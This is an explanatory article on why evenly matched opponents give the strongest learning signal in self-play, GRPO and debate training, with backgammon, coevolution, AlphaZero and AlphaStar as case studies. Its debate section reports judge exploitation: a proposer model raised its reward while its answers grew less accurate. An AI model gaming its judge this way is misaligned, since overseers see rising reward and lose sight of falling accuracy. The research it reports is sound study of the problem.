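# Opponent strength and the learning signal in self-play and debate training

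## What a program learns from winning and losing

Self-play trains a program by having it compete against current or earlier versions of itself. Programmers have used it to produce strong players of backgammon, Go and StarCraft II, and more recently to train language models, which can play word games, set each other problems, or argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The method needs no expert teacher because the rules determine who won and the opponent improves along with the learner.

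The results are also nearly all the information the program gets. If one side wins almost every game, the results barely vary, and neither side learns much about which moves helped. The opponent's strength therefore affects how much the program learns, as well as whether it wins. The common advice is to match the learner with an opponent it beats about half the time. A short mathematical argument supports this for plain win-or-lose games. It uses a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward.

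### Policy, reward and baseline

A *policy* is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. For each situation, it gives a probability to each available action. In a board game, the situation is the position and the action is a move. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A *reward* is a number the program receives after one or more actions, typically 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training changes the program's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the average reward.

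Policy-gradient methods do this by playing games and then making the actions that went well more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the whole family to one line:

change in parameters ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make an action more likely. Ψ is a single number for how well things went. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

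The formula comes from differentiating the average reward. That average is a sum over all possible games, each game's reward times its probability, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so the gradient is itself an average: reward times ∇ log π, over the games the program actually plays. A trainer can therefore estimate it from a sample of games. The opponent's move probabilities drop out, because the learner's parameters do not affect them. (Strictly speaking they do when both players share parameters, as in self-play, but trainers generally ignore this and treat the other player as part of the environment.)

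The simplest choice for Ψ is the reward itself, which gives an update that is right on average but noisy. A program that wins nine games in ten would reinforce nearly everything it does, including its blunders, and would need very many games to learn to prefer better moves. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, usually the average reward, and what remains is the *advantage*. *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in the AI company OpenAI's teaching materials, explains why this doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so the directions ∇ log π, weighted by those probabilities, cancel out, as does any constant multiple of them. Subtracting the baseline also reduces the noise.

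For a learner with win rate p the baseline is p. A win then has advantage 1 − p and a loss has advantage −p. At a win rate of 90% that means +0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss, so the usual result barely moves the program and the unusual one moves it a lot. (Where the two sides of a game have different jobs, trainers may keep a separate baseline for each role.)

### Why even matches carry the most signal

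The program wins with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, so its average squared advantage is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is the *outcome variance*, a measure of how much results differ between attempts. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The same factor sits in front of the update. Averaging the advantage times ∇ log π separately over wins and losses gives

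expected update = p(1 − p) × (average direction in wins − average direction in losses)

The bracket is the contrast between what the program did when it won and what it did when it lost. A lopsided match scales this contrast down, however informative it is. Noise also shrinks, but more slowly, because the typical size of one game's update falls only with the square root of p(1 − p). If the other terms stay about the same, the number of games a trainer needs to detect the signal therefore grows as 1/(p(1 − p)), so a 99% win rate requires about 25 times as many games as a 50% win rate. Two methods for choosing training tasks rest on versions of this argument. *GenEnv* (2025) derives that the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). *SPEED-RL* (2025) derives that, for most of the policy-gradient algorithms in common use, the signal-to-noise ratio gets much worse near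 success rates of 0% and 100%.

One can also reach p(1 − p) by starting from skill. An *Elo rating*, from the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a number for playing strength, and the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the win rate:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If s is the skill difference in units of about 174 Elo points, the curve is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its slope is e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s))², which equals p(1 − p). This is also the variance of the outcome, so the variance equals the rate at which the win rate rises with skill. The table gives the figures for four skill gaps. Its last column is for the next part of the argument, which concerns small groups of games.

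| Elo gap | Win rate of the stronger side | p(1 − p) | Rise in win rate from 10 more Elo points | Chance that eight games all end alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.4 percentage points | 0.8% |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 0.5 | 47% |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.06 | 92% |

A player who is 800 points ahead and improves by another 10 gains about one extra win in 1,800 games. Real improvement also hardly shows in the results of a player who is 800 points behind.

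The two derivations are the same calculation. The bracket in the expected update is the direction that most quickly raises the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), and on Elo's curve the log-odds are the skill difference s. If skill were a single number, the bracket would be the same against every opponent, and the opponent's strength would matter only through p(1 − p). But skill in most games is not a single number, and a stronger opponent may exploit a weakness that an equal one never finds. The contrast between wins and losses is then more informative against the stronger opponent, which could partly make up for the smaller p(1 − p). *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which concerns the choice of training prompts for language models, accordingly presents reward variance as a practical proxy for how much there is to learn and names gradient norms and curvature as more direct measures.

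### Eight attempts at the same task

Trainers seldom know p exactly. With language models, they commonly have the model attempt the same task several times and use the group's average reward as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method of this kind, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of their variance).

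In a group of eight attempts with rewards of 1 or 0, if four succeed, the average is 0.5, and the update makes the four successes more likely and the four failures less likely. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero and the program does not change, even though the computer has generated eight full attempts. The same happens if all eight fail.

*Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts all succeed or all fail as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For eight attempts, this is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9, 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99. The paper uses maths problems, but the formula also applies to eight games against an opponent that stays fixed while they are played, since that opponent has the same effect as a problem of fixed difficulty.

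Some trainers discard these empty groups. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, sample more prompts than they need and drop those whose answers all earned the same reward. This keeps the training batches full, but generating the dropped answers still takes compute. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a small second model to predict, before any attempt, how much the rewards on a question would vary, and picked questions with a high prediction. They tested this with five language models on a pool of over three million maths problems. At the same number of training steps, all five were more accurate than with plain GRPO, by between 2.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the variance matters in practice. Their theory gives only an upper bound on the size of the gradient, proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and they describe it as a simplified intuition,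 since the contrast between successes and failures also differs from question to question.

### How much one step can achieve

An update can happen and still achieve little. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, asked how much progress one training step can make on a problem that the model currently solves with probability a. Their method, SEELE, rests on this bound:

improvement from one step ≤ a(1 − a) / 2β

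The improvement here is in the quantity that training optimises. β weights a penalty, common in this kind of training, for moving the policy far from a reference version. The bound is quadratic in the solve rate and peaks at 50%.

The proof approximates the reward term by a straight line and the penalty by a parabola, both around the current parameters. Under these approximations, the best step brings an improvement of 1/(2β) times the squared slope of the solve rate a, where distance in parameter space is measured by how much the policy's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues then apply the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. The reward of a single attempt is an unbiased estimate of a with variance a(1 − a), so the squared slope cannot exceed a(1 − a).

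The bound is an upper limit on progress, so its peak at a 50% solve rate does not show that actual progress is greatest there. The model might still learn nothing from a problem it solves half the time. The proof also assumes rewards of 0 or 1, a step small enough for the approximations to hold, and a gradient free of sampling noise. An appendix extends the bound to several successive updates with clipping, which limits how far each attempt can push the policy. The peak stays at 50%, assuming also that the same limits on the policy's curvature apply to all problems.

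Li and colleagues collected 22,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts, and gave the models in training the opening steps of a worked solution as a hint. They adjusted the length of the hint for each problem until the model's solve rate was close to a target. Across targets from 25% to 75%, final accuracy was highest at 50% and fell about equally on either side. For the smallest model, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 24.2% with plain GRPO, 32.1% with hints of random length, and 34.2% with SEELE, their method of adjusting hints. So most of the ten-point gain seems to come from giving hints at all, and about two points from steering the solve rate to 50%.

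### Self-play and the debate game

In a symmetrical game, self-play automatically produces even matches. The program and its copy have the same skill, so each wins half the time, however good they become. The win rate therefore doesn't measure progress. To tell whether the program is improving, trainers have to play its current version against older, frozen versions or outside opponents and compute Elo ratings from the results.

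Many games are asymmetrical, and in these, sharing one set of parameters does not guarantee an even match. One example is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. A *proposer* offers an answer to a question, a *critic* argues against it or assesses it, and a *judge* decides whether to accept it. The judge is usually a weaker model or a person and does not change during training, and the verdict is the reward.

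Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, built a debate game for maths problems at Google DeepMind. One language model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, and a smaller frozen model from the same family judges each debate by voting eight times. The proposer's reward is r, the fraction of votes in which the judge accepts its answer, and the critic's is 1 − r. Whether the two roles are equally likely to win depends on the questions, the judge and the rules, such as how much each side may write. A model could easily win nine debates in ten as critic and one in ten as proposer.

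### Where the even-match rule needs correction

The p(1 − p) formula assumes that each game ends in 1 or 0 and that the result is the only feedback. The first assumption fails when a debate is scored by eight votes. A proposer that wins every debate, some by eight votes to none and some by five to three, receives rewards that range from 0.625 to 1, and it can learn from the differences. Using eight votes also reduces noise. When the judge casts a single vote, part of the outcome variance comes from the judge's own inconsistency, since it might decide differently if it saw the same debate again. Averaging eight independent votes divides that part by eight and leaves the differences between answers intact. But if every debate ends eight to none for the same side, the variance is zero, as it is in a win-or-lose game that one side always wins.

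Draws reduce the variance of results, even between equal players. If they draw a fraction d of their games, at half a point each, and split the rest evenly, the variance is (1 − d)/4. With 90% draws it is 0.025, which is no higher than in a game without draws where one side wins 97% of the time. All the games in a group of eight would then have the same result 43% of the time.

Some algorithms train a *value function*, which estimates the final reward to expect from each position. The learner can then get feedback on every move from the *temporal-difference residual*, which is any reward at that move, plus the estimate for the new position, minus the estimate for the old one. Lambert describes how the widely used algorithm PPO gives each token its own value in this way, while methods without a value function assign every token of an answer the same advantage. With move-by-move feedback, a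 program that loses 99 games in 100 can still be penalized for the particular move that cut its chances of winning from 5% to 1%.

If the only real reward comes at the end of the game, a value function makes learning more efficient by assigning credit to the right moves, but it does not increase the total variance of the learning signal. With an accurate value function and a fixed starting position, the residuals over a game add up to the final advantage, and their squares add up, on average, to exactly p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. More information has to come from another source, such as points that players score during the game.

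One exception is rare wins. If only one attempt in the earlier group of eight succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that success an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Variance* that such rare events are useful for training, because one success on a hard task shows clearly what to do and one failure on an easy task shows clearly what to avoid. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on only two prompts, one that it solved about once in eight attempts and one that it failed about once in eight. This beat training on two prompts selected by a common variance-based rule. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, a hard American school competition, the model solved 22.2% at least once in eight tries, against 16.8% when trained on the rule's prompts.

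This result probably doesn't refute the even-match rule. The rule that did worse, as Pang and colleagues describe it, ranks prompts by how much their accuracy has varied over training, which differs from p(1 − p) at a given moment. Training on two prompts is also an extreme case. But the result does show that a win rate of one in eight can be workable, at least when training always pairs it with a win rate of seven in eight.

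However, rare successes make the update noisy. When one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, half of the total push on the parameters comes from that attempt, and its accidental features are reinforced along with its good ones. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the part of the update that comes from successes rests on very few samples, often one, and becomes more reliable as successes become more common. At a success rate of one in eight, about a third of groups contain no success and produce no update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the noise worse when a trainer mixes many tasks in one batch. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division raises the minimum noise of a task's update in proportion to 1/variance. Other things equal, this minimum is 25 times as high for a task with a 99% success rate as for one with a 50% rate,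 so the tasks the program can learn least from add the most noise.

Some trainers start with tasks the model gets right about half the time, then move to harder ones. *CVPO* (2026) gives the most weight to such questions and shifts it towards harder ones when learning stalls. The rationale is that by then the model has usually mastered the simple problems and explored the difficult ones too little. The tasks can become too hard, though, because a learner that never wins has no success to reinforce, and normalising cannot supply one.

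### Varied results and right results

Even when results differ enough to learn from, winning may not match what the trainer wants. This is hardly a concern in chess, where the trainer wants a program that wins. In a debate, the trainer wants true answers but rewards favourable verdicts.

Suppose that half of a proposer's answers are correct. One judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while another accepts 20% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Under either judge, the proposer wins half the time, the outcome variance is at its maximum of 0.25, and eight attempts almost never all have the same outcome. Yet training makes the proposer more accurate under the first judge and less accurate, at the same rate, under the second. A judge that tosses a coin also produces a variance of 0.25, but the proposer can learn nothing from its decisions.

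Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put this into a formula. Let J be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The two judges above have J = 0.6 and J = −0.6, and the coin has J = 0. For GRPO with win-or-lose rewards, they derive that the share x of wrong answers changes over training as

dx/dt = −η × (J/σ) × x²(1 − x)²

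where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J stays above zero, errors by the judge mostly slow learning down and do not change where it ends. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with the turn near zero.

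The reassuring half of this result depends on J staying constant, and Rad and colleagues note that it may drift. There is good reason to expect J to fall when the judge is a fixed model, because training raises the share of whichever wrong answers the judge happens to accept. The same judge then faces a harder mix of answers and tells right from wrong less well. This is *judge exploitation*, which papers also call judge hacking or reward hacking.

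When Kenton and colleagues had the proposer face the judge without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers to the maths problems. In this condition, they used those answers only for measurement. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, whereas training on the correct answers reached about 77%. A trainer without an answer key, which is the situation debate is meant for, would have seen only the rising reward and could not have known when to stop.

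## Backgammon, board games and coevolution: learning from opponents that are too strong

Self-play goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, but its first major success came in the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied it to backgammon. Two players race their pieces in opposite directions by rolling dice, and each can send a lone enemy piece back to the start. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, came close to the best human players. Researchers soon disagreed about why. Some credited the evenly matched opponent that self-play supplies, while Tesauro credited how the program learned from every move.

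### A correction after every move

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that takes in a board position and estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program scores every position it can legally reach and picks the best one for the side to move. The same network plays both sides. After each move the program changes the network's weights (its parameters) in proportion to the temporal-difference residual, here simply the new estimate minus the old one:

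change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and α is a small learning rate. ∇Yₖ is the direction that raises the estimate for position k, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. Suppose White's estimated chance of winning drops from 60% to 45% in one step. The difference of −0.15 lowers the estimate for the position just before the drop. With λ = 0.5, the position before that gets half the weight, and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

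White gets these corrections whether it wins or loses, but only the final result brings in outside information. The weights start out random, so the early estimates are uninformative. The result first corrects the estimate for the last position, and over many games its influence spreads back towards the opening.

Self-play was enough to train Tesauro's TD-Gammon network from random initial play. Its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play, but within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features of the position, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie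 by a single point.

Tesauro partly credited the dice for his program's success. They push the program into positions it would not choose, and they help ensure that even random games end with a result. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may explore only a small part of the possible positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Other researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go.

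### How far hill-climbing got

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University suspected that TD-Gammon's learning rule mattered less than the game and the self-play set-up. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), they replaced the rule with a much cruder one that gave no feedback on individual moves. They started with a "champion" network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, and added random noise to the weights to produce a challenger. The two played a few games, and if the challenger won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

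After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The best network reached about 45%. Pollack and Blair judged this about equal to Tesauro's 1992 networks, which he built before adding expert features, and concluded that his learning rule was not essential.

It was hard to tell a better challenger from a lucky one. At first a challenger had to win at least three games out of four, which an equally strong challenger would do 31% of the time if the games were independent. Pollack and Blair reduced the luck by playing games in pairs with the same dice and the sides reversed, and later raised the threshold to five out of six and then seven out of eight. An equal challenger meets the last threshold only about 3.5% of the time, but one that wins 55% of its games on average meets it only 6% of the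 time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, raising the threshold on the same timetable, nine runs failed, apparently because it rose too early and almost no challenger could pass. All ten runs succeeded when they raised it only after more than 15% of recent challengers had won.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, then tested the effect of opponent strength directly. The champion and the challenger each played the same fixed opponent with the same dice, instead of playing each other. The champion's weights changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. The fixed opponents were three champions saved from the original run after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds.

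Against the weakest of the three fixed opponents, learning was fast at first, when the learner won about half its games, and slowed as it began to win most of them. Against the strongest, learning was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate rose towards 50%. Using the champion as the opponent worked better than using any of the three. The p(1 − p) argument closely predicts this pattern. If champion and challenger each beat the fixed opponent with probability p, independently, the champion loses and the challenger wins in a fraction p(1 − p) of pairs, and only those pairs change the champion. Giving the champion and challenger the same dice rolls lowers this fraction, but it still approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

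This is the clearest early evidence that an overly strong opponent slows learning, though each curve averages only four runs. Pollack and Blair also mention a second possible cause of the result. A learner that trains against one fixed opponent may pick up habits that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, whereas self-play corrects the opponent's weaknesses during training.

### Tesauro's reply

In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval for the first time. The one with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won almost 56% of 10,000 games, while theirs won 40 to 45%. He converted this gap to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale of human tournaments, where about 400 points separate an average player from a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, he reached at most 41%.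 The weights in his copy stayed very small, and a network with small weights can only add up the values of separate features, so it can't learn, for instance, that a strong point on the board becomes a liability later in the game.

Both programs trained against an opponent of equal strength, so the gap must come from how they learned. Tesauro's network also trained on fewer games, about 100,000, while the hill-climber played at least two in each of its 100,000 rounds. Besides using move-by-move feedback, Tesauro's rule computes a useful direction in which to change every weight. Hill-climbing tries one random direction among thousands, so it would probably have lagged even with better feedback.

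Pollack and Blair also argued that backgammon is unusually well suited to self-play, and the reply does not refute this. They took positions from games that their final network played against itself and played each one to the end 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning, p, typically stayed between 15% and 85%. Even at the ends of that range, p(1 − p) is 0.13, about half its maximum, so the network could still learn from the consequences of nearly every move. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead in property tends to grow.

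Pollack and Blair also saw that even results don't guarantee learning. Two copies of a program could learn to take turns losing by making bad moves early on. Each would win half the time, which maximizes the outcome variance, but neither would improve. They called this kind of dead end a *mediocre stable state* and thought that backgammon prevents this one because an early mistake rarely decides the game.

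### A perfect trainer and a narrow pupil

Susan Epstein had varied the trainer more widely in *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (1994). Her program, Hoyle, learned small board games without dice or hidden information, such as tic-tac-toe. It learned from the course of a game as well as its result, for example by storing positions from which a player was bound to win or lose. Epstein trained it against a perfect player, fallible players that sometimes moved at random, and itself, then tested it against opponents ranging from perfect to very poor.

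Training against a perfect player prepared Hoyle poorly for other opponents. A perfect player never makes a mistake, so the learner never sees the positions that follow an opponent's mistake. In tic-tac-toe, the training games follow the same few sequences of moves and end in draws. When a beginner later plays an odd move, the learner faces an unfamiliar position and may miss an easy win or even lose.

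Random errors by the trainer added variety, but not reliably, because random moves can easily miss the positions that matter most. A program that directs its own training through self-play can also overlook important situations. The most effective method, which Epstein called lesson and practice, alternated short periods of play against an expert with longer periods of self-play. Tesauro thought the idea was worth trying in backgammon.

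Pollack and Blair's learner rarely changed because it rarely won. Hoyle could learn from games it did not win, but training against a perfect player held it back because it saw only a small range of positions. The same problem would arise even if the trainer explained every move, as long as the explanations covered only the trainer's own games.

### Two populations that lose touch

In *coevolution*, two populations of candidate solutions evolve against each other. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) traces its use in problem-solving to Daniel Hillis, who was evolving sorting networks, fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order. Hillis also evolved a population of test lists, which earned points when the networks failed to sort them. The best resulting network needed only one more comparison than the best known.

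Researchers call the problem-solvers *hosts* and the populations that test them *parasites*. Parasites often have the easier task. For example, it is easier to find a list that is hard to sort than a network that sorts every list. If every parasite beats every host, all parasites score the same, as do all hosts, so selection cannot favor any individual and both populations drift at random. This is called *disengagement*, and it is the evolutionary counterpart of a training batch in which every attempt earns the same reward.

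The remedy in Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), is to stop rewarding parasites for winning as much as possible. They borrowed the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not get to spread. Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by that of the best parasite in its generation. Its fitness is then

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here λ is the *virulence*, a setting between 0.5 and 1, and is unrelated to Tesauro's λ. Fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x = λ. The table gives the fitness of parasites that each met five hosts, assuming that the best parasite won all five contests.

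| Contests won | λ = 1 (maximum) | λ = 0.75 (moderate) | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cartlidge and Bullock chose each parent by drawing five individuals and taking the fittest, so only the ranking of fitness scores matters. With virulence λ = 0.75, a parasite that loses one contest in five leaves more offspring than one that loses none. The hosts that beat it then score higher than the others, so selection can favor them.

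They tried this on a toy problem with an exact measure of progress. Each population had 25 strings of 100 binary digits, all zeros at first, and the string with more ones won a contest. Mutations produced a one 75% of the time in the parasites and 50% of the time in the hosts, which gave the parasites an advantage. In a typical run at maximum virulence, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175 and again from 250 to 500. Each time, they drifted back towards 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts, the levels that mutation alone would produce. When the researchers replayed the same run but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, the populations did not disengage again. With λ = 0.75 from the beginning, they never disengaged, and both ended up better than they would have alone.

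At lower virulence, the populations tended to stay in close competition but stall short of the best solution, because the parasites were no longer challenging enough. The formula also can't help populations that have already disengaged completely, because if all parasites win every contest, they all have x = 1 and get the same fitness. Larger populations, or more opponents per individual, made disengagement rarer without any change to the reward.

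Cartlidge reports that reduced virulence also worked in more complex domains and beat the only known rival methods. But the right λ changes as the gap between the two sides widens or narrows. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) presents a method that adjusts λ automatically and tests it on sorting networks and maze navigation. For much the same reason, some trainers of language models now reward a problem-setting model for posing moderately difficult problems.

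### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, combined an equal opponent with much richer feedback. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by p and v, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts form a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours better moves than p does. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

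(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over the available moves. The first term teaches the network to predict the result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, in every position and for both winner and loser. Go has no dice, so the program added noise to the search and picked its first 30 moves partly at random, much as Tesauro had suggested for games without chance. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to none.

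The current best network generated the training games. Each new candidate played it 400 times and replaced it only by winning more than 55% of the games, a lead of about 35 Elo points. An equally strong candidate would pass only about 2% of the time, while one with a true win rate of 55% would pass about half the time. The match served the same purpose as Pollack and Blair's test for lucky challengers, but had enough games to filter them out reliably. The best network played both sides of the training games, so the 55% threshold was not a target for the learner's win rate.

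AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, dropped the gate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the latest network always generated the games, without first having to beat the previous best network. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The gate was evidently not essential, but the match doesn't show whether removing it helped, because AlphaZero differed in other ways too.

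### Was the opponent's strength to blame?

A player that is too strong to learn from as an opponent can still be a good source of training targets. The final version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone was rated 3,055. If Elo's formula holds over such a wide gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network would have learned practically nothing from those games if its only feedback had been the result, but it reached a superhuman level by training on targets from the same search.

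A strong opponent hurt learning in the backgammon experiment because the learner had only the final result to learn from, and that result was nearly always the same. Feedback on every move does not necessarily solve this problem, since a value function does not make the results it learns from more varied. AlphaGo Zero's search has a similar limit because it relies on the value estimate v, which the network learns from game results. Games between evenly matched players kept those results informative.

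None of these experiments tested the point directly by trying move-by-move learning against opponents of several strengths. The closest work at the time was Sebastian Thrun's chess program, which learned by temporal differences from games against Gnuchess, an established program. Tesauro called its early results encouraging but gave no figures.

Using search as a teacher also requires the program to simulate exactly what follows from each move. This takes little compute in Go and chess, but it is much harder in StarCraft II, where players act in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing.

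## StarCraft II: choosing opponents from a pool of past players

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A match of about ten minutes involves thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It played without search. Its main reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so what it could learn depended heavily on whom it played. DeepMind kept a pool of frozen past players and chose opponents from it according to how often the learner beat them.

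### Going in circles

A learner is always evenly matched with a copy of itself, but learning to beat that copy is not always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock learns to play paper against its own copy, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three changes the program is back where it started.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the failure to an assumption behind self-play, that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. They prove that any symmetrical game between two opposed players is the sum of a transitive part, in which ratings settle who wins, and a cyclic part, in which every player's wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Their simplest example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each player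 is a point in a disc, and the score of player v against player w is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

To do better against w, player v should move in the direction (w₂, −w₁). In self-play w is a copy of v, so the direction is (v₂, −v₁), which is at right angles to v's position. The player therefore circles the centre instead of moving towards it, and because its steps have a finite size, it also drifts slowly outwards. A player at the centre draws with everyone. Any other player can be beaten, and the further it is from the centre, the more heavily it can lose to a well-chosen opponent.

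Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common at middling skill and become rarer near the top, where skill decides most games. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. These strategies are weak and people are unlikely to play them, but a program that learns by trial and error could encounter some.

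The classic remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the learner plays all its past versions equally often. In the disc game, past versions spread around the centre average out to a player at the centre, and no move gains anything against them. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, here a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. The latest version on its own may still be easy to exploit, because the guarantee covers only the mixture.

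### Two ways to weight the pool

Playing every past version equally wastes games. If a learner beats 80 of its 100 past versions 99% of the time, four-fifths of its games have an outcome variance of 0.01. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which draws each opponent with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is the learner's current win rate against that opponent. They used two versions of f:

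hard weighting: f(x) = (1 − x)^p

matched weighting: f(x) = x(1 − x)

The exponent p is a positive setting, and a higher p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. The table shows a pool of four opponents with p = 2.

| Learner's win rate x | Equal shares | Hard weighting | Matched weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 15% |
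| *Average outcome variance per game* | 0.149 | 0.134 | 0.196 |

In this example the hard weighting gives less varied results than equal shares do, because the learner spends most of its time losing to one opponent. So the strength of the learning signal can't be the reason for using it. Vinyals and colleagues say they want an agent that beats everyone in the pool, rather than one with a good average win rate. Suppose a learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time, and one specialist beats the learner 90% of the time. The specialist lowers the learner's average win rate by less than one percentage point. It gets 1% of the games under both equal shares and the matched weighting, because x(1 − x) is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, but 45% under the hard weighting.

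The hard and matched weightings differ much less for a learner that wins more than half its games against every opponent in the pool, because both then favour the strongest opponents, which are the closest to an even match. Vinyals and colleagues used the hard weighting by default and the matched one for struggling agents, since playing only the hardest opponents can waste games.

Either formula needs up-to-date win rates. An opponent that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero, and if the two never play again, the estimated win rate won't change even if the learner forgets how to win. AlphaStar's trainers ran extra evaluation games to keep the estimates current. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses a safeguard that takes less compute. It assigns 90% of the selection probability by the matched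 weighting and splits the other 10% equally among all opponents. It estimates x from the last 32 games and starts from the assumption that all win rates are equally likely, so 32 straight wins count as 97%, not 100%.

### The league

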